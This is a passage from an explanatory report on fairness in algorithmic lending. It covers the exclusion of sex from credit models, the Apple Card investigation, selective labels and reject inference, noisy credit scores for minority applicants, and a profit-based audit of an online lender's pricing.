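- Canada and the European Union let lenders collect the data but not use sex as a feature in the models that decide on individual loans.
- The United States generally bars lenders from doing either for this type of loan.

Kelley and colleagues measured discrimination by comparing the repayment rates of approved women and approved men. If approved women repay more often, the lender may be holding women to a higher standard. In the invented example, when the model includes sex, 94.2% of approved women and 93% of approved men repay, a gap of 1.2 points. When the model excludes sex, the lender approves only people with five years of experience, and the rates are 96% and 93%, a gap of 3 points, which is 2.5 times as large.

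In the Home Credit simulation, leaving out sex increased discrimination on this measure nearly 2.8 times and reduced the lender's profit by about 0.25%. The ratio doesn't show how many women lost loans, and the small change in profit suggests that most affected applicants were close to the cut-off. The measure also has the inframarginality problem from the Boston debate. In the invented example, a gap of 1.2 points remains even though the model that includes sex applies the same 10% limit to everyone. The growth in the gap is better evidence than its size, because the simulation changed only the rules about sex.

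Machine learning models discriminated less than logistic regression and earned the lender more. Leaving out sex distorts the weights on the other features in logistic regression, while in the machine learning models it mainly changed which features the training process created and selected. Kumar and colleagues warned that flexible models can infer an applicant's sex from other features. But this can help women when the label is repayment and women repay better.

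Kelley and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the harm without giving the model each applicant's sex. One was to balance the training data by removing some men or adding more women. In the invented example, equal numbers of men and women lower the predicted default rate for three years of experience to 9.5%, so the lender approves everyone. The women get loans, but so do men with a 12% default rate, on whom the lender loses money. The researchers also tested using data on sex to choose the model's settings but not to fit its weights.

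The most effective of these methods was to predict each applicant's sex and use the prediction in the model. The predictions were up to 91% accurate, far better than the Taiwanese data seem to allow, probably because the Home Credit records are much richer. Using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. A lender would need to train the prediction model in a country that lets it collect data on applicants' sex. In the United States, basing a decision on an applicant's predicted sex would probably count as disparate treatment.

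These repairs address a different problem from the repairs Tenev tested. Tenev had added the link between ethnicity and refusals, so removing that link's influence made the scores more accurate. In the Home Credit simulation, however, sex does help predict repayment. Averaging the predictions for men and women, weighted by their shares of past borrowers, would produce the same 11% that hurt women with three years of experience in the example.

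The result from Home Credit may not hold for every lender, because leaving out sex helps women if they repay *worse* than men with similar files. But the result has some support from the United States, where Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that one online lender's model overestimated women's risk.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, David Heinemeier Hansson, a technology entrepreneur, complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share most property. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was 10 times his wife's even though they had no separate accounts or assets, according to PaymentsJournal. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, said it did not know applicants' gender or marital status.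 Within days it reviewed both cases and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, the New York State Department of Financial Services (2021) analyzed the issuing bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 Apple Card applicants from New York, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints. Using regression, it found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact, but it criticized the bank for poor customer service and for making customers wait six months before they could appeal their credit limits.

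The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions on the people who had complained. For each decision, the bank pointed to lawful factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared finances often had different credit records, though many complainants assumed they should get the same terms. In some couples, only one spouse was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had only one. The spouse with fewer accounts had less evidence of repaying debts, even if both had contributed to the payments.

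Apple Card also didn't allow authorized users, who can spend on another person's account without a credit check of their own. Spouses therefore had to apply separately, which exposed the difference in their records. The department warned that relying on a spouse's card can leave someone with a weaker credit history, because lenders may give less weight to accounts held by someone else.

The investigation reasonably tested whether the bank treated women worse than men with similar credit records, but it could not detect discrimination that had already shaped those records. The department acknowledged this, noting that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination, and that lenders develop and test new models on data that may contain it.

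The regression also compared applicants with similar credit characteristics, and as Tenev warned, such a comparison is unlikely to find much wrong with a group-blind model. The department did not publish the size of the gap before these adjustments or the list of characteristics it held constant. It also did not explain how it identified applicants' sex, which credit card lenders are generally not allowed to ask about. If it had to estimate sex from first names, for instance, mistakes could have made a real gap look smaller.

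Comparing credit decisions also cannot reveal the problem that Kelley and colleagues studied, in which women are safer borrowers than men with the same file. Detecting it requires repayment records. When the department published its report in March 2021, the first Apple Card customers had been making payments for about a year and a half, but the report does not compare the default rates of men and women with the same predicted risk.

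## Models trained on repayment, rejected applicants and thin credit files

The models in Tenev's test copied unfair refusals because they were trained to predict past approvals. Training a model on repayment avoids this, but the data leave out every refused applicant, including those whom loan officers refused unfairly. This problem is called selective labels. It can make a model too harsh or too lenient on a group, depending on whom the officers refused and how the lender fills in the missing outcomes.

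Repayment data can be missing for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 16% ended in default. It rejected the other 86% of applications, and nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. The default rate among all applicants would have been 2% if all the rejected applicants had repaid and 89% if none had.

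Even the recorded features are not fully comparable. LendingClub's file of issued loans may list an amount the company had reduced, while its file of rejected applications lists the amount requested. An analyst who combines the files could mistake such differences in record-keeping for differences between applicants.

### Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 500 with a 5% risk of default and 500 with a 20% risk. Loan officers can identify the safer applicants by interviewing them but don't record what they learn, so the files look alike except for a feature, such as neighborhood, that reveals the group. The officers approve everyone in group A but only the safer half of group B.

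A model trained on these approvals learns to refuse group B more often, since the officers approved 100% of group A and 50% of group B. The two groups of applicants are equally risky, but a model trained on repayment rates group B as safer because 5% of its borrowers defaulted (25 of 500), compared with 12.5% of group A's (125 of 1,000).

Lenders' usual remedy is reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid had they been given loans. These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions used to make them.

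| Treatment of the 500 refused applicants in group B | Estimated default rate for all of group B |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5% |
| Assume they would repay like approved applicants with the same file | 5% |
| Assume they would all default | 52.5% |
| Their actual risk | 12.5% |

A lender that scores rejected applicants with a model trained only on approved ones assumes that applicants from both groups with the same file would repay at the same rate. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, scored 264 rejected applicants this way. The model rated 256 of them as high risk and none as low risk, and the study concluded that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But none of the 264 had a chance to repay, so the result shows only that their files resembled those of the riskier approved borrowers.

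Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind reject inference in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026). More elaborate statistics may not help. A German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit, accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults. Bücker and colleagues published a correction for rejected applicants' missing outcomes in 2013. One of them re-examines it in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) and argues that the data cannot supply the information the correction requires.

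The invented lender has the same problem. Its records would be identical if the 500 group B applicants its officers refused had carried a 5% risk instead of 20%, so no one can tell from those records whether the officers turned away good risks or bad ones.

Reject inference can also do harm when a lender retrains its model repeatedly. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that accuracy can rise while recall collapses. Recall is the share of actual cases that a model identifies.

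Selective labels also distort fairness audits. An auditor can calculate approval rates for everyone, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that any measure involving repayment is incomplete. In each group, 875 of the 1,000 applicants would repay. The officers approved all 875 in group A but only 475 in group B, or 54%. An auditor who has only the approved loans cannot find this gap, because everyone known to have repaid was approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

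### How unfair refusals can make a group look safer

When loan officers discriminate against a group, a model trained on repayment of the loans they approved can favor that group. Rambachan and Roth (2020) call this "bias reversal" in *Bias In, Bias Out?* and prove that, under certain conditions, the model's predictions for a group become more favorable as the officers become stricter with it.

In their theory, officers approve applicants whose chance of repaying is at least $c$, but require $c+\tau$ from the disfavored group. For a member of that group with recorded features $x$, a model trained on the approved loans predicts a chance of repayment of

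$$\mu(x) + E[U \mid U \ge c+\tau-\mu(x)]$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the average chance of repaying among all the group's applicants with those features. $U$ is how far the officer's unrecorded information puts an individual above or below that average.

In group B, the average chance of repaying is 87.5%, and the interview shows whether each applicant's chance is 80% or 95%. Suppose the cutoff $c$ is 80%. If the officers were unbiased, $\tau$ would be zero, they would approve everyone, and the model would predict 87.5%, as it does for group A. If $\tau$ is 10 points, group B's applicants need a 90% chance of repaying, so only those at 95% get loans, and the model's prediction for the whole group rises to 95%.

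Rambachan and Roth's proof compares a model trained on loans approved by biased officers with one trained on loans approved by less biased officers. They take no position on whether either model would treat the group fairly.

The reversal requires officers to act on relevant information that the records omit. If they had recorded the interview results, the model could have learned from group A that applicants with poor interviews default 20% of the time, and applied that to group B. The officers must also discriminate by setting a stricter cut-off for group B. If they had instead refused half of group B at random, its borrowers would have defaulted at the true rate of 12.5%, and the model would have rated the groups equally. The proof still holds if officers' judgments contain some random error, but Rambachan and Roth note that discrimination based on stereotypes could produce different results.

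If analysts count refused applicants as defaults, as Samad and colleagues did, group B's default rate becomes 52.5%, compared with 12.5% for group A, and the model inherits the officers' bias. The proof also assumes that the repayment label is unbiased. That assumption fails if a lender overcharges group B and so causes some of the group's borrowers to default.

The outcome is less certain for the group-blind models that US lenders use. If nothing in the files distinguished the two groups, the model would predict 10% for everyone, the average across all 1,500 loans. If other features identify the group almost perfectly, the reversal remains. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on which applicants the officers refuse. Suppose most of group A lives in one county and most of group B in another, and the officers refuse risky members of group B who live in group A's county. The remaining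 loans in that county look safer, which mainly helps group A.

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013, not on loans. Unlike prejudiced lenders, prejudiced police record more outcomes for the group they disfavor, because they search more of its members, but the same reasoning applies. The researchers deleted some recorded searches to simulate different degrees of police bias. As the simulated bias against Black pedestrians grew, a model trained to predict contraband placed fewer of them in the riskier half, while a model trained to predict the decision to search placed more of them there. The simulation supports the theory but doesn't show that real lending records meet the theory's conditions.

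Where a reversal occurs, it may not last. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the cycle in which a lender scores all applicants, approves those above a cut-off and then observes repayment only for them. If the invented lender set a 10% limit on risk, its model would approve all of group B and nobody in group A. The new loans would show that group B's default rate is 12.5%, and the next model would refuse both groups. Those refused would include 1,000 applicants with a risk of only 5%, whom the officers could have identified from an interview.

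### Less accurate scores for minority and low-income applicants

A model can predict a group's overall default rate correctly and still be bad at telling which of its members will repay. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this problem using anonymized credit reports on 50 million Americans from the credit bureau TransUnion. They linked the reports to property deeds, data on lenders and a marketing database. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses with a version of BISG, and classified people in the bottom quarter of estimated incomes as low-income.

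Credit reports don't list refusals, so Blattner and Nelson had to infer them. They treated a credit check by a mortgage lender as an application, and counted it as refused if no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. This produced about 20 million approvals and 27 million refusals. Many of the people counted as refused had probably changed their minds or failed to buy the house. The method implies that lenders refused 62.6% of minority applicants and 45.5% of others, several times the rates that Bhutta and colleagues found in HMDA data.

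For reject inference, Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. They tested this substitute for mortgage default on approved applicants, whose mortgages they could also follow. Of those who defaulted on another loan, 42% also defaulted on the mortgage, compared with 4% of the rest. However, only 35% of mortgage defaulters had defaulted on another loan. The substitute is still much better evidence than a score from a model trained on approved applicants, because it records how rejected applicants actually repaid other debts.

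Blattner and Nelson then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted these defaults. It put about 14% of pairs of defaulters and non-defaulters in the wrong order among non-minority applicants (AUC 0.863) and about 20% among minority applicants (AUC 0.805). The gap by income was larger, with an AUC of 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants.

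These errors, which Blattner and Nelson call noise, go in both directions, so a noisy score can be too high for a bad borrower or too low for a good one. Their simulations show that noise alone can make two groups with the same score default at different rates, if the groups' underlying risks differ. Miscalibration, such as Coots and colleagues found at an online lender, is therefore not enough to identify its cause.

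### Why separate and reweighted models barely helped

The lower accuracy could come from how analysts build the models. If credit history predicts default differently in each group, a single formula will mostly fit the majority, and a separate model for each group should help. If the training data contain too few minority applicants, giving those applicants more weight should help.

Blattner and Nelson tried both remedies on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities, using 219 features from their credit reports. The table gives each model's AUC for predicting defaults on non-mortgage loans.

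| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| XGBoost, one model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Neither remedy changed XGBoost's gap by more than 0.001. The separate models relied on much the same features, with similar effects, so there was little in the single model to correct. Separate versions of a logistic regression with 35 features brought no real improvement either, even though it was worse at identifying minority applicants. This suggests that separation didn't fail to help XGBoost only because the model could already identify them.

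XGBoost was more accurate for minority applicants than VantageScore was for everyone else. The comparison favors XGBoost because it was trained on the same kind of applicants and defaults used in the test. Still, the result suggests that a better model can help minority applicants even if most of the gap remains.

Much of the accuracy gap between minority and other applicants comes from differences in their credit files. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score was also less accurate for people with a serious past default, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have one. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file based on past defaults, length of history, number of accounts and whether there was a mortgage. Differences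 in the mix of files accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap between minority and other applicants, and 53% of the gap by income.

In this comparison, a file was thin if it had fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. About 43% of minority applicants had thin files, compared with 30% of others. Almost all of this difference came from thin files that also contained a serious default, which 24% of minority applicants and 11% of others had. A program that only adds accounts to people's files would therefore leave part of the problem in place.

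Differences in file type did not explain the rest of the gap. Among people with thin files and no past default, the AUC was 0.752 for minority applicants and 0.827 for others. Blattner and Nelson suspected that credit bureaus were missing defaults on payday loans, which are small, short-term and expensive, but adding payday records did not narrow the gap. Another possibility is that minority and low-income households have less stable incomes, so their first default depends more on events after the application. If so, even complete credit files would not make the scores equally accurate.

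### What a simulated lender shows about approvals

To find out how much noise affects approvals, Blattner and Nelson simulated a mortgage lender that receives a credit score and other information about each applicant. With the score alone, the lender's estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness would be

$$x = ws + (1-w)\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

Here $s$ is the score and $\mu$ is the average creditworthiness of the applicant's group. The weight $w$ depends on how much creditworthiness varies within the group ($\sigma_\theta^2$) and on how noisy the score is ($\sigma_u^2$). Suppose the group average is 50, the cut-off is 60 and an applicant scores 70. If the score is precise and $w$ is 0.8, the estimate is 66 and the lender approves the loan. If the score is noisy and $w$ is 0.4, the estimate is 58 and the lender refuses the same applicant.

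To estimate how well real lenders separate good risks from bad, the researchers used examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, in which regulators check whether banks serve poorer areas. Banks lend more in these areas shortly before an examination, so the extra loans go to people near the cut-off for approval. If these borrowers default much more often than the average borrower, the banks must have been good at judging risk.

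For refinancing loans, the default rate near the cut-off was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. Comparing these borrowers largely avoids the inframarginality problem from the Boston debate, because it leaves out those who qualified easily. The rates show no sign that banks held minority applicants to the stricter cut-off that Rambachan and Roth's theory requires. But the standard errors are 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points, so the data could also fit a sizable difference in either direction.

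Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. They then changed the information available to the simulated lender. In the table, a refusal is mistaken if the applicant's true risk met the lender's standard.

| Information available | Non-minority applicants approved | Minority applicants approved | Mistaken refusals of minority applicants |
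|---|---|---|---|
| Current scores and other information | 54.5% | 37.4% | 9.7% |
| Credit scores only | 53.6% | 37.4% | 14.0% |
| Equally precise scores for both groups | 54.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |

In Blattner and Nelson's simulation, making credit scores equally precise for both groups cut the approval gap from 17.1 to 9.1 points without changing either group's actual risk. They attribute nearly half of the 8-point reduction to fewer mistaken refusals. The lender also mistakenly approved fewer bad risks, so it could break even with a different cut-off. Removing everything but the credit score from applications raised mistaken refusals, so the other information partly makes up for noisy scores.

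For low-income applicants, equal precision raised the approval rate only from 35.7% to 36.5%, and mistaken refusals became more common. It roughly halved the disparity in approval rates only for minority applicants, although according to the paper's abstract it can do so for disadvantaged groups.

Unlike a real lender, the simulated one is also given each group's average risk and the amount of noise in its scores. A real lender that used race in this way would commit disparate treatment. The approval rates also count everyone who never took out a mortgage as refused. The 8-point gain is therefore good evidence that noise matters, but it doesn't predict how many more people real lenders would approve.

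### How a refusal can keep a file thin

Blattner and Nelson suggest that unequal access to credit can perpetuate itself, which they call "credit score hysteresis". Suppose a bank refuses a 22-year-old woman a credit card, so she has no account to build a payment record with. Ten years later she has two accounts, while a friend the bank approved has twelve. The woman may never have missed a payment, but lenders have less evidence of this and less reason to trust her score. If they refuse her again, her file stays thin.

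A new model can learn from an applicant's thin credit file without any record of why it is thin. Her credit report also lists the checks lenders made when she applied for credit, and such checks were among the suspected proxies for race in the Wells Fargo case.

Differences in credit scores begin early and last. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports that the gap between the average scores of white and Black Americans is 97 points at age 30 and 92 points at age 60. Lasting effects of early refusals would produce this pattern, but so could lasting differences in income and wealth. Blattner and Nelson also raise the possibility of such lasting effects, known as hysteresis, but don't test it.

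Refused applicants can improve their finances and apply again, but some need to make larger changes than others to be approved. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) measured the smallest set of changes that would turn each refusal into an approval. For instance, one applicant might need $200 more income and another $400. In mortgage data, refused women needed larger changes than refused men, even when the model met standard fairness tests. Adding a penalty for this difference during training reduced it by more than half and changed the model's predictions only modestly.

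Fang and colleagues argue that applicants who would have to make larger changes to qualify for a loan are less likely to reverse a refusal, and that the refusal may deprive them of the money they need to improve their finances. The refusal would also keep them out of the data used to train the next model. However, Fang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hu and co-authors, which found that models trained on past human decisions can reduce bias as well as spread it, depending on market conditions.

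### Who gains from a more flexible model

Lenders can also try to extract more information from the credit files they already have. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used traditional and machine learning models to predict defaults on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated mortgage market, the new models expanded lending overall but widened differences in interest rates between racial groups.

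An invented example shows how both can happen. A simple model predicts a 6% default rate for 200 borrowers with the same credit score, 100 from each of two groups. A flexible model also uses changes in their card balances, and correctly separates those with a 3% risk from those with a 9% risk.

| Group | 3% risk | 9% risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 5.4% |
| B | 40 | 60 | 6.6% |

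If the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 5%, the simple model refuses all 200 borrowers. The flexible model approves 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, so both groups gain, but their approval rates differ by 20 points. If the limit is 7%, the simple model approves everyone, while the flexible model refuses 40 people in group A and 60 in group B. The flexible model is more accurate in both cases, and group B does worse than group A because more of its members are risky.

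A flexible model could also widen the gap by inferring each borrower's race from combinations of features and using it to predict default. Fuster and colleagues call this triangulation. They attribute most of the change to flexibility, a better fit between the permitted features and default, rather than to triangulation. This agrees with Blattner and Nelson's finding that separate models for each group added little. It also means removing proxies would not prevent most of the widening.

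More accurate predictions for a group don't necessarily lead to more loans for it. In Blattner and Nelson's test, replacing logistic regression with XGBoost raised the AUC by about 0.05 for both minority and non-minority applicants. But the AUC measures only how well a model ranks people within a group, and a better ranking can move more of one group's members above the lender's risk limit.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) found a similar pattern in 20,000 applications to an unnamed digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression without sensitive characteristics had an AUC of 0.734 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 for a disadvantaged group defined by both ethnicity and social position. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but its adverse impact ratio was lower, at 0.58. Even with the logistic regression,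 good borrowers in the disadvantaged group were 16.5 percentage points less likely to get a favorable decision than other good borrowers.

These results need caution, although a peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *Risks*. Alcarva reports that 15.2% of the applicants defaulted within a year. Lenders observe repayment only on loans they approve, so the sample probably excludes refused applicants or relies on estimates for them. The logistic regression's Brier score is also suspiciously poor at 0.162. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and predicting a 15.2% risk for everyone would give a better one of about 0.129. The model may have overestimated risk because its training data contained too many defaults, as the German Credit sample does. If so, the approval gaps would depend on how Alcarva set the cut-off.

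Reweighting the training data raised the adverse impact ratio to 0.85, above the four-fifths benchmark, and reduced the AUC by only 0.011. When Blattner and Nelson tested reweighting for a different aim, equal accuracy, it failed. A lender can equalize approval rates by changing how it ranks the two groups, but this gives it no new information about which people with thin files will repay.

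## An audit of 80,000 loans priced by an online lender's model

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, uses data from a real lender, whereas Blattner and Nelson had to simulate one. A large US online lender provided records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including the monthly payments and all the features its software had used to estimate risk. The average loan was about $9,400 at an annual percentage rate (APR) of 19.6%, and 11.3% of borrowers defaulted.

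The software approved and priced every loan without human involvement and without using race or sex. As with Tenev's models, a regression that held all the features constant would show no gap between groups, so Coots and colleagues instead compared the lender's profits on each group.

### How the profit test works

A lender that prices loans accurately charges riskier borrowers enough extra interest to cover their defaults. Loans to every group should then earn about the same return, even if some groups default more often. Coots and colleagues credit this idea to Gary Becker, one of the critics of the Boston study.

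They measured profit with the internal rate of return, the annual rate $r$ that satisfies

$$L = \sum_t \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $L$ is the amount lent and $C_t$ is the payment that the lender receives after $t$ years. Suppose it lends $1,000 and receives $550 after one year and $605 after two. At a rate of 10%, the first payment is worth 550/1.1 = $500 today and the second is worth 605/1.21 = $500. Together they equal the $1,000 lent, so the return is 10%. If the borrower stops paying after the first $550, the return is −45%.

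In the invented example below, a lender makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000 to each group and wants to earn 8%. Borrowers who default repay nothing.

| | Predicted defaults | Interest rate | Actual defaults | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 20% | 10 | 8% |
| Group B, risk predicted accurately | 5 | 13.7% | 5 | 8% |
| Group B, risk overestimated | 10 | 20% | 5 | 14% |

When the lender predicts risk accurately, the groups' default rates differ but its returns don't, so the test largely avoids the inframarginality problem from the Boston debate. When the lender overestimates group B's risk, it overcharges the group and earns an extra 6 points of return.

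The test covers only the price of loans the lender made. If a lender refused half of its minority applicants at random and priced the other half's loans accurately, its returns would be equal across groups and the test would not detect the discrimination.

### What the lender earned from each group

Coots and colleagues combined all the payments from each group and calculated one return for the group.

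| Group | Average APR | Default rate | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Women paid almost the same interest rate as men but defaulted less often, so they paid too much relative to their risk. Black borrowers paid about the same rate as Hispanic borrowers but defaulted more often. They paid 0.8 percentage points more than white borrowers, but not enough to cover their higher default rate. In this sense, the lender's pricing favored Black borrowers and men.

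The lender didn't know its borrowers' race or sex, so it estimated race from surname and address, using BISG, and sex from first names. It had no estimate of race for 15% of borrowers or of sex for 17%. Coots and colleagues weighted each loan by the estimated probabilities, which tends to understate real gaps.

Other errors could exaggerate the gaps. If people in mostly Black neighborhoods default more often whatever their race, using BISG makes part of that difference look like a difference between races. Fisher and colleagues warn about this kind of violation. Coots and colleagues got similar results when they assigned each borrower to the most likely group, but that check relies on the same BISG estimates.

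### Whether risk aversion or shopping explains the gaps

The profit test assumes that the lender wants the same return from everyone. This lender wanted more from riskier borrowers. It measured their risk by the cumulative loss rate, the share of the loan that it expected never to get back:

$$\text{Cumulative loss rate} = \frac{1}{P_0}\sum_t f(t)\,(P_t-R_t)$$

Here $P_0$ is the original loan, $f(t)$ is the probability of default in month $t$, $P_t$ is the amount still owed then, and $R_t$ is what the lender expects to recover. Suppose a $10,000 loan has a 10% chance of default when the borrower still owes $6,000, and the lender would recover $1,000. The expected loss is 10% of $5,000, or $500, so the cumulative loss rate is 5%.

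Risk aversion can't explain why loans to Black borrowers and men were less profitable than other loans. A risk-averse lender might accept lower returns on purpose from safer groups, but these groups were among the riskiest. The lender had set some of its highest target returns for them, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent them. Risk aversion should therefore have made their loans slightly more profitable than others.

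Another possibility is that Black applicants and men shop around more and accept only cheap loans. To test this, Coots and colleagues used a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They used completed loans to estimate how returns depended on risk, loan size and APR, then predicted what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. Predicted returns were lower overall, but they were still lowest for Black applicants and lower for men than for women.

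This test is less conclusive than the one for risk aversion because only 14.7% of approved applicants took a loan, and the prediction is based on the assumption that those who declined would have repaid like similar borrowers who accepted. Acceptance rates provide some further evidence. Black applicants accepted 16.4% of the time and white applicants 13.4%, the opposite of what we'd expect if Black applicants were choosier. Men accepted slightly less often than women (13.8% against 15.4%), so shopping around is a more plausible partial explanation for the gap between men and women.

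### Errors in the group-blind model

Coots and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to miscalibration. They couldn't check this directly because the lender withheld its risk score, so they trained an XGBoost model on the 2019 loans using the lender's features, excluding race and sex. They split the loans into five parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no loan was scored by a model trained on it.

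The rebuilt model's predictions matched actual default rates for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men. It clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's.

The lender's model could have made different errors from the rebuilt one, so Coots and colleagues also looked at the interest rates the lender charged. If the lender had judged risk accurately, borrowers paying the same APR should have defaulted about equally often. But Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers at the same APR, and women defaulted less often than men. This is stronger evidence about the lender than the rebuilt model alone, because it uses the lender's own prices.

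These errors could have appeared without the lender treating anyone unfairly. In Kelley and colleagues' simulations of other consumer loans, leaving sex out of the model was enough to disadvantage women. Rambachan and Roth's theory of bias reversal probably doesn't explain the errors, because no loan officers decided on these loans.

Many borrowers were still repaying these loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the pandemic reduced Black borrowers' incomes more than those of other borrowers with similar files, the difference in defaults could be larger than in normal years.

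### What adding race and sex would change

Coots and colleagues then trained a second model that included the estimated probabilities of each borrower's race and sex. Its predictions matched default rates in every group. This is unsurprising, since the researchers used the same probabilities to define the groups when they checked the model.

To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers fitted formulas that predicted the lender's approvals and prices from the group-blind risk score, then replaced that score with the new model's. The changes below are in percentage points.

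| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average APR |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | About +1 | Little change |
| Women | +1.5 | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |

Black applicants would lose from the more accurate model. An extra 0.8 percentage points would cost about $115 in total on a three-year loan of $7,500 at the average rate that Black borrowers accepted in the later data. Losing access to the loan could matter more. Women would gain mainly through more approvals, because their average rate would hardly change. These estimates are rough because the formulas only approximate the lender's decisions.

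US law forbids this correction as disparate treatment, even if the lender uses only estimates of race and sex. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) bars lenders from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", except where the law specifically allows it. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, as amended in 2026, still prohibits lenders from using information to discriminate by race or sex.

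Leaving the model uncorrected could also break the law. Coots and colleagues argue that price differences unrelated to risk might count as disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. They add that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for such differences and have rejected appeals to "market forces". A lender might therefore be unable to defend the differences by showing that they come from how people shop for loans.

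That argument became harder to make on July 21, 2026, when a rule removing disparate impact from the CFPB's regulations under the 1974 Act took effect (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to stop the change (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). For now, the CFPB's rules prevent a lender from using sex to correct prices that are too high for women, but generally don't treat such prices as discrimination when a neutral model sets them.

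### Similar errors in credit scores

The audit covers one lender, but studies of credit scores have found errors in the same direction. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit reports to census and tax records for more than 25 million people, so it could use self-reported race instead of estimating it.

They compared people who had the same VantageScore 4.0 credit score in 2016 and checked whether any of their accounts fell at least 90 days behind over the next four years. Among those with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell behind, compared with 52% of Hispanic, 47% of white and 39% of Asian people. The follow-up ended in June 2020, so the pandemic can't explain most of the difference. Black 25-year-olds were 23% more likely to fall behind than white 25-year-olds with the same score. The difference narrowed by age 30, as credit reports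 recorded more of each person's history, but never disappeared.

These results support the audit's finding about Black borrowers, although the outcome measured is different. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports that young adults' first missed payments are often on phone or utility bills, whereas Coots and colleagues measured repayment of the loans themselves. Bakker and colleagues also found that credit scores were too favorable to Hispanic people compared with white people, but the rebuilt model in the audit was accurate for both groups.

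By contrast, the company behind VantageScore reported in 2022 that the score was equally accurate across racial groups. It had inferred race from the racial make-up of each zip code. Bakker and colleagues also found little difference when they used this method, so it had hidden most of the gap. BISG adds surnames and usually uses smaller areas, but the zip code result is another reason to suspect that the audit understated the true differences. Results also vary by population. Bakker and colleagues note that a later version of Blattner and Nelson's study found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants.

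A credit score can be too favorable to a group on average and still be too low for members who repay reliably. Bakker and colleagues found that Black people had lower scores than white people with the same later repayment. If reliable and unreliable borrowers have similar files, they get similar scores, and the reliable ones pay higher rates because the others default. The online lender may have charged Black borrowers too little as a group while overcharging many of those who repaid in full.

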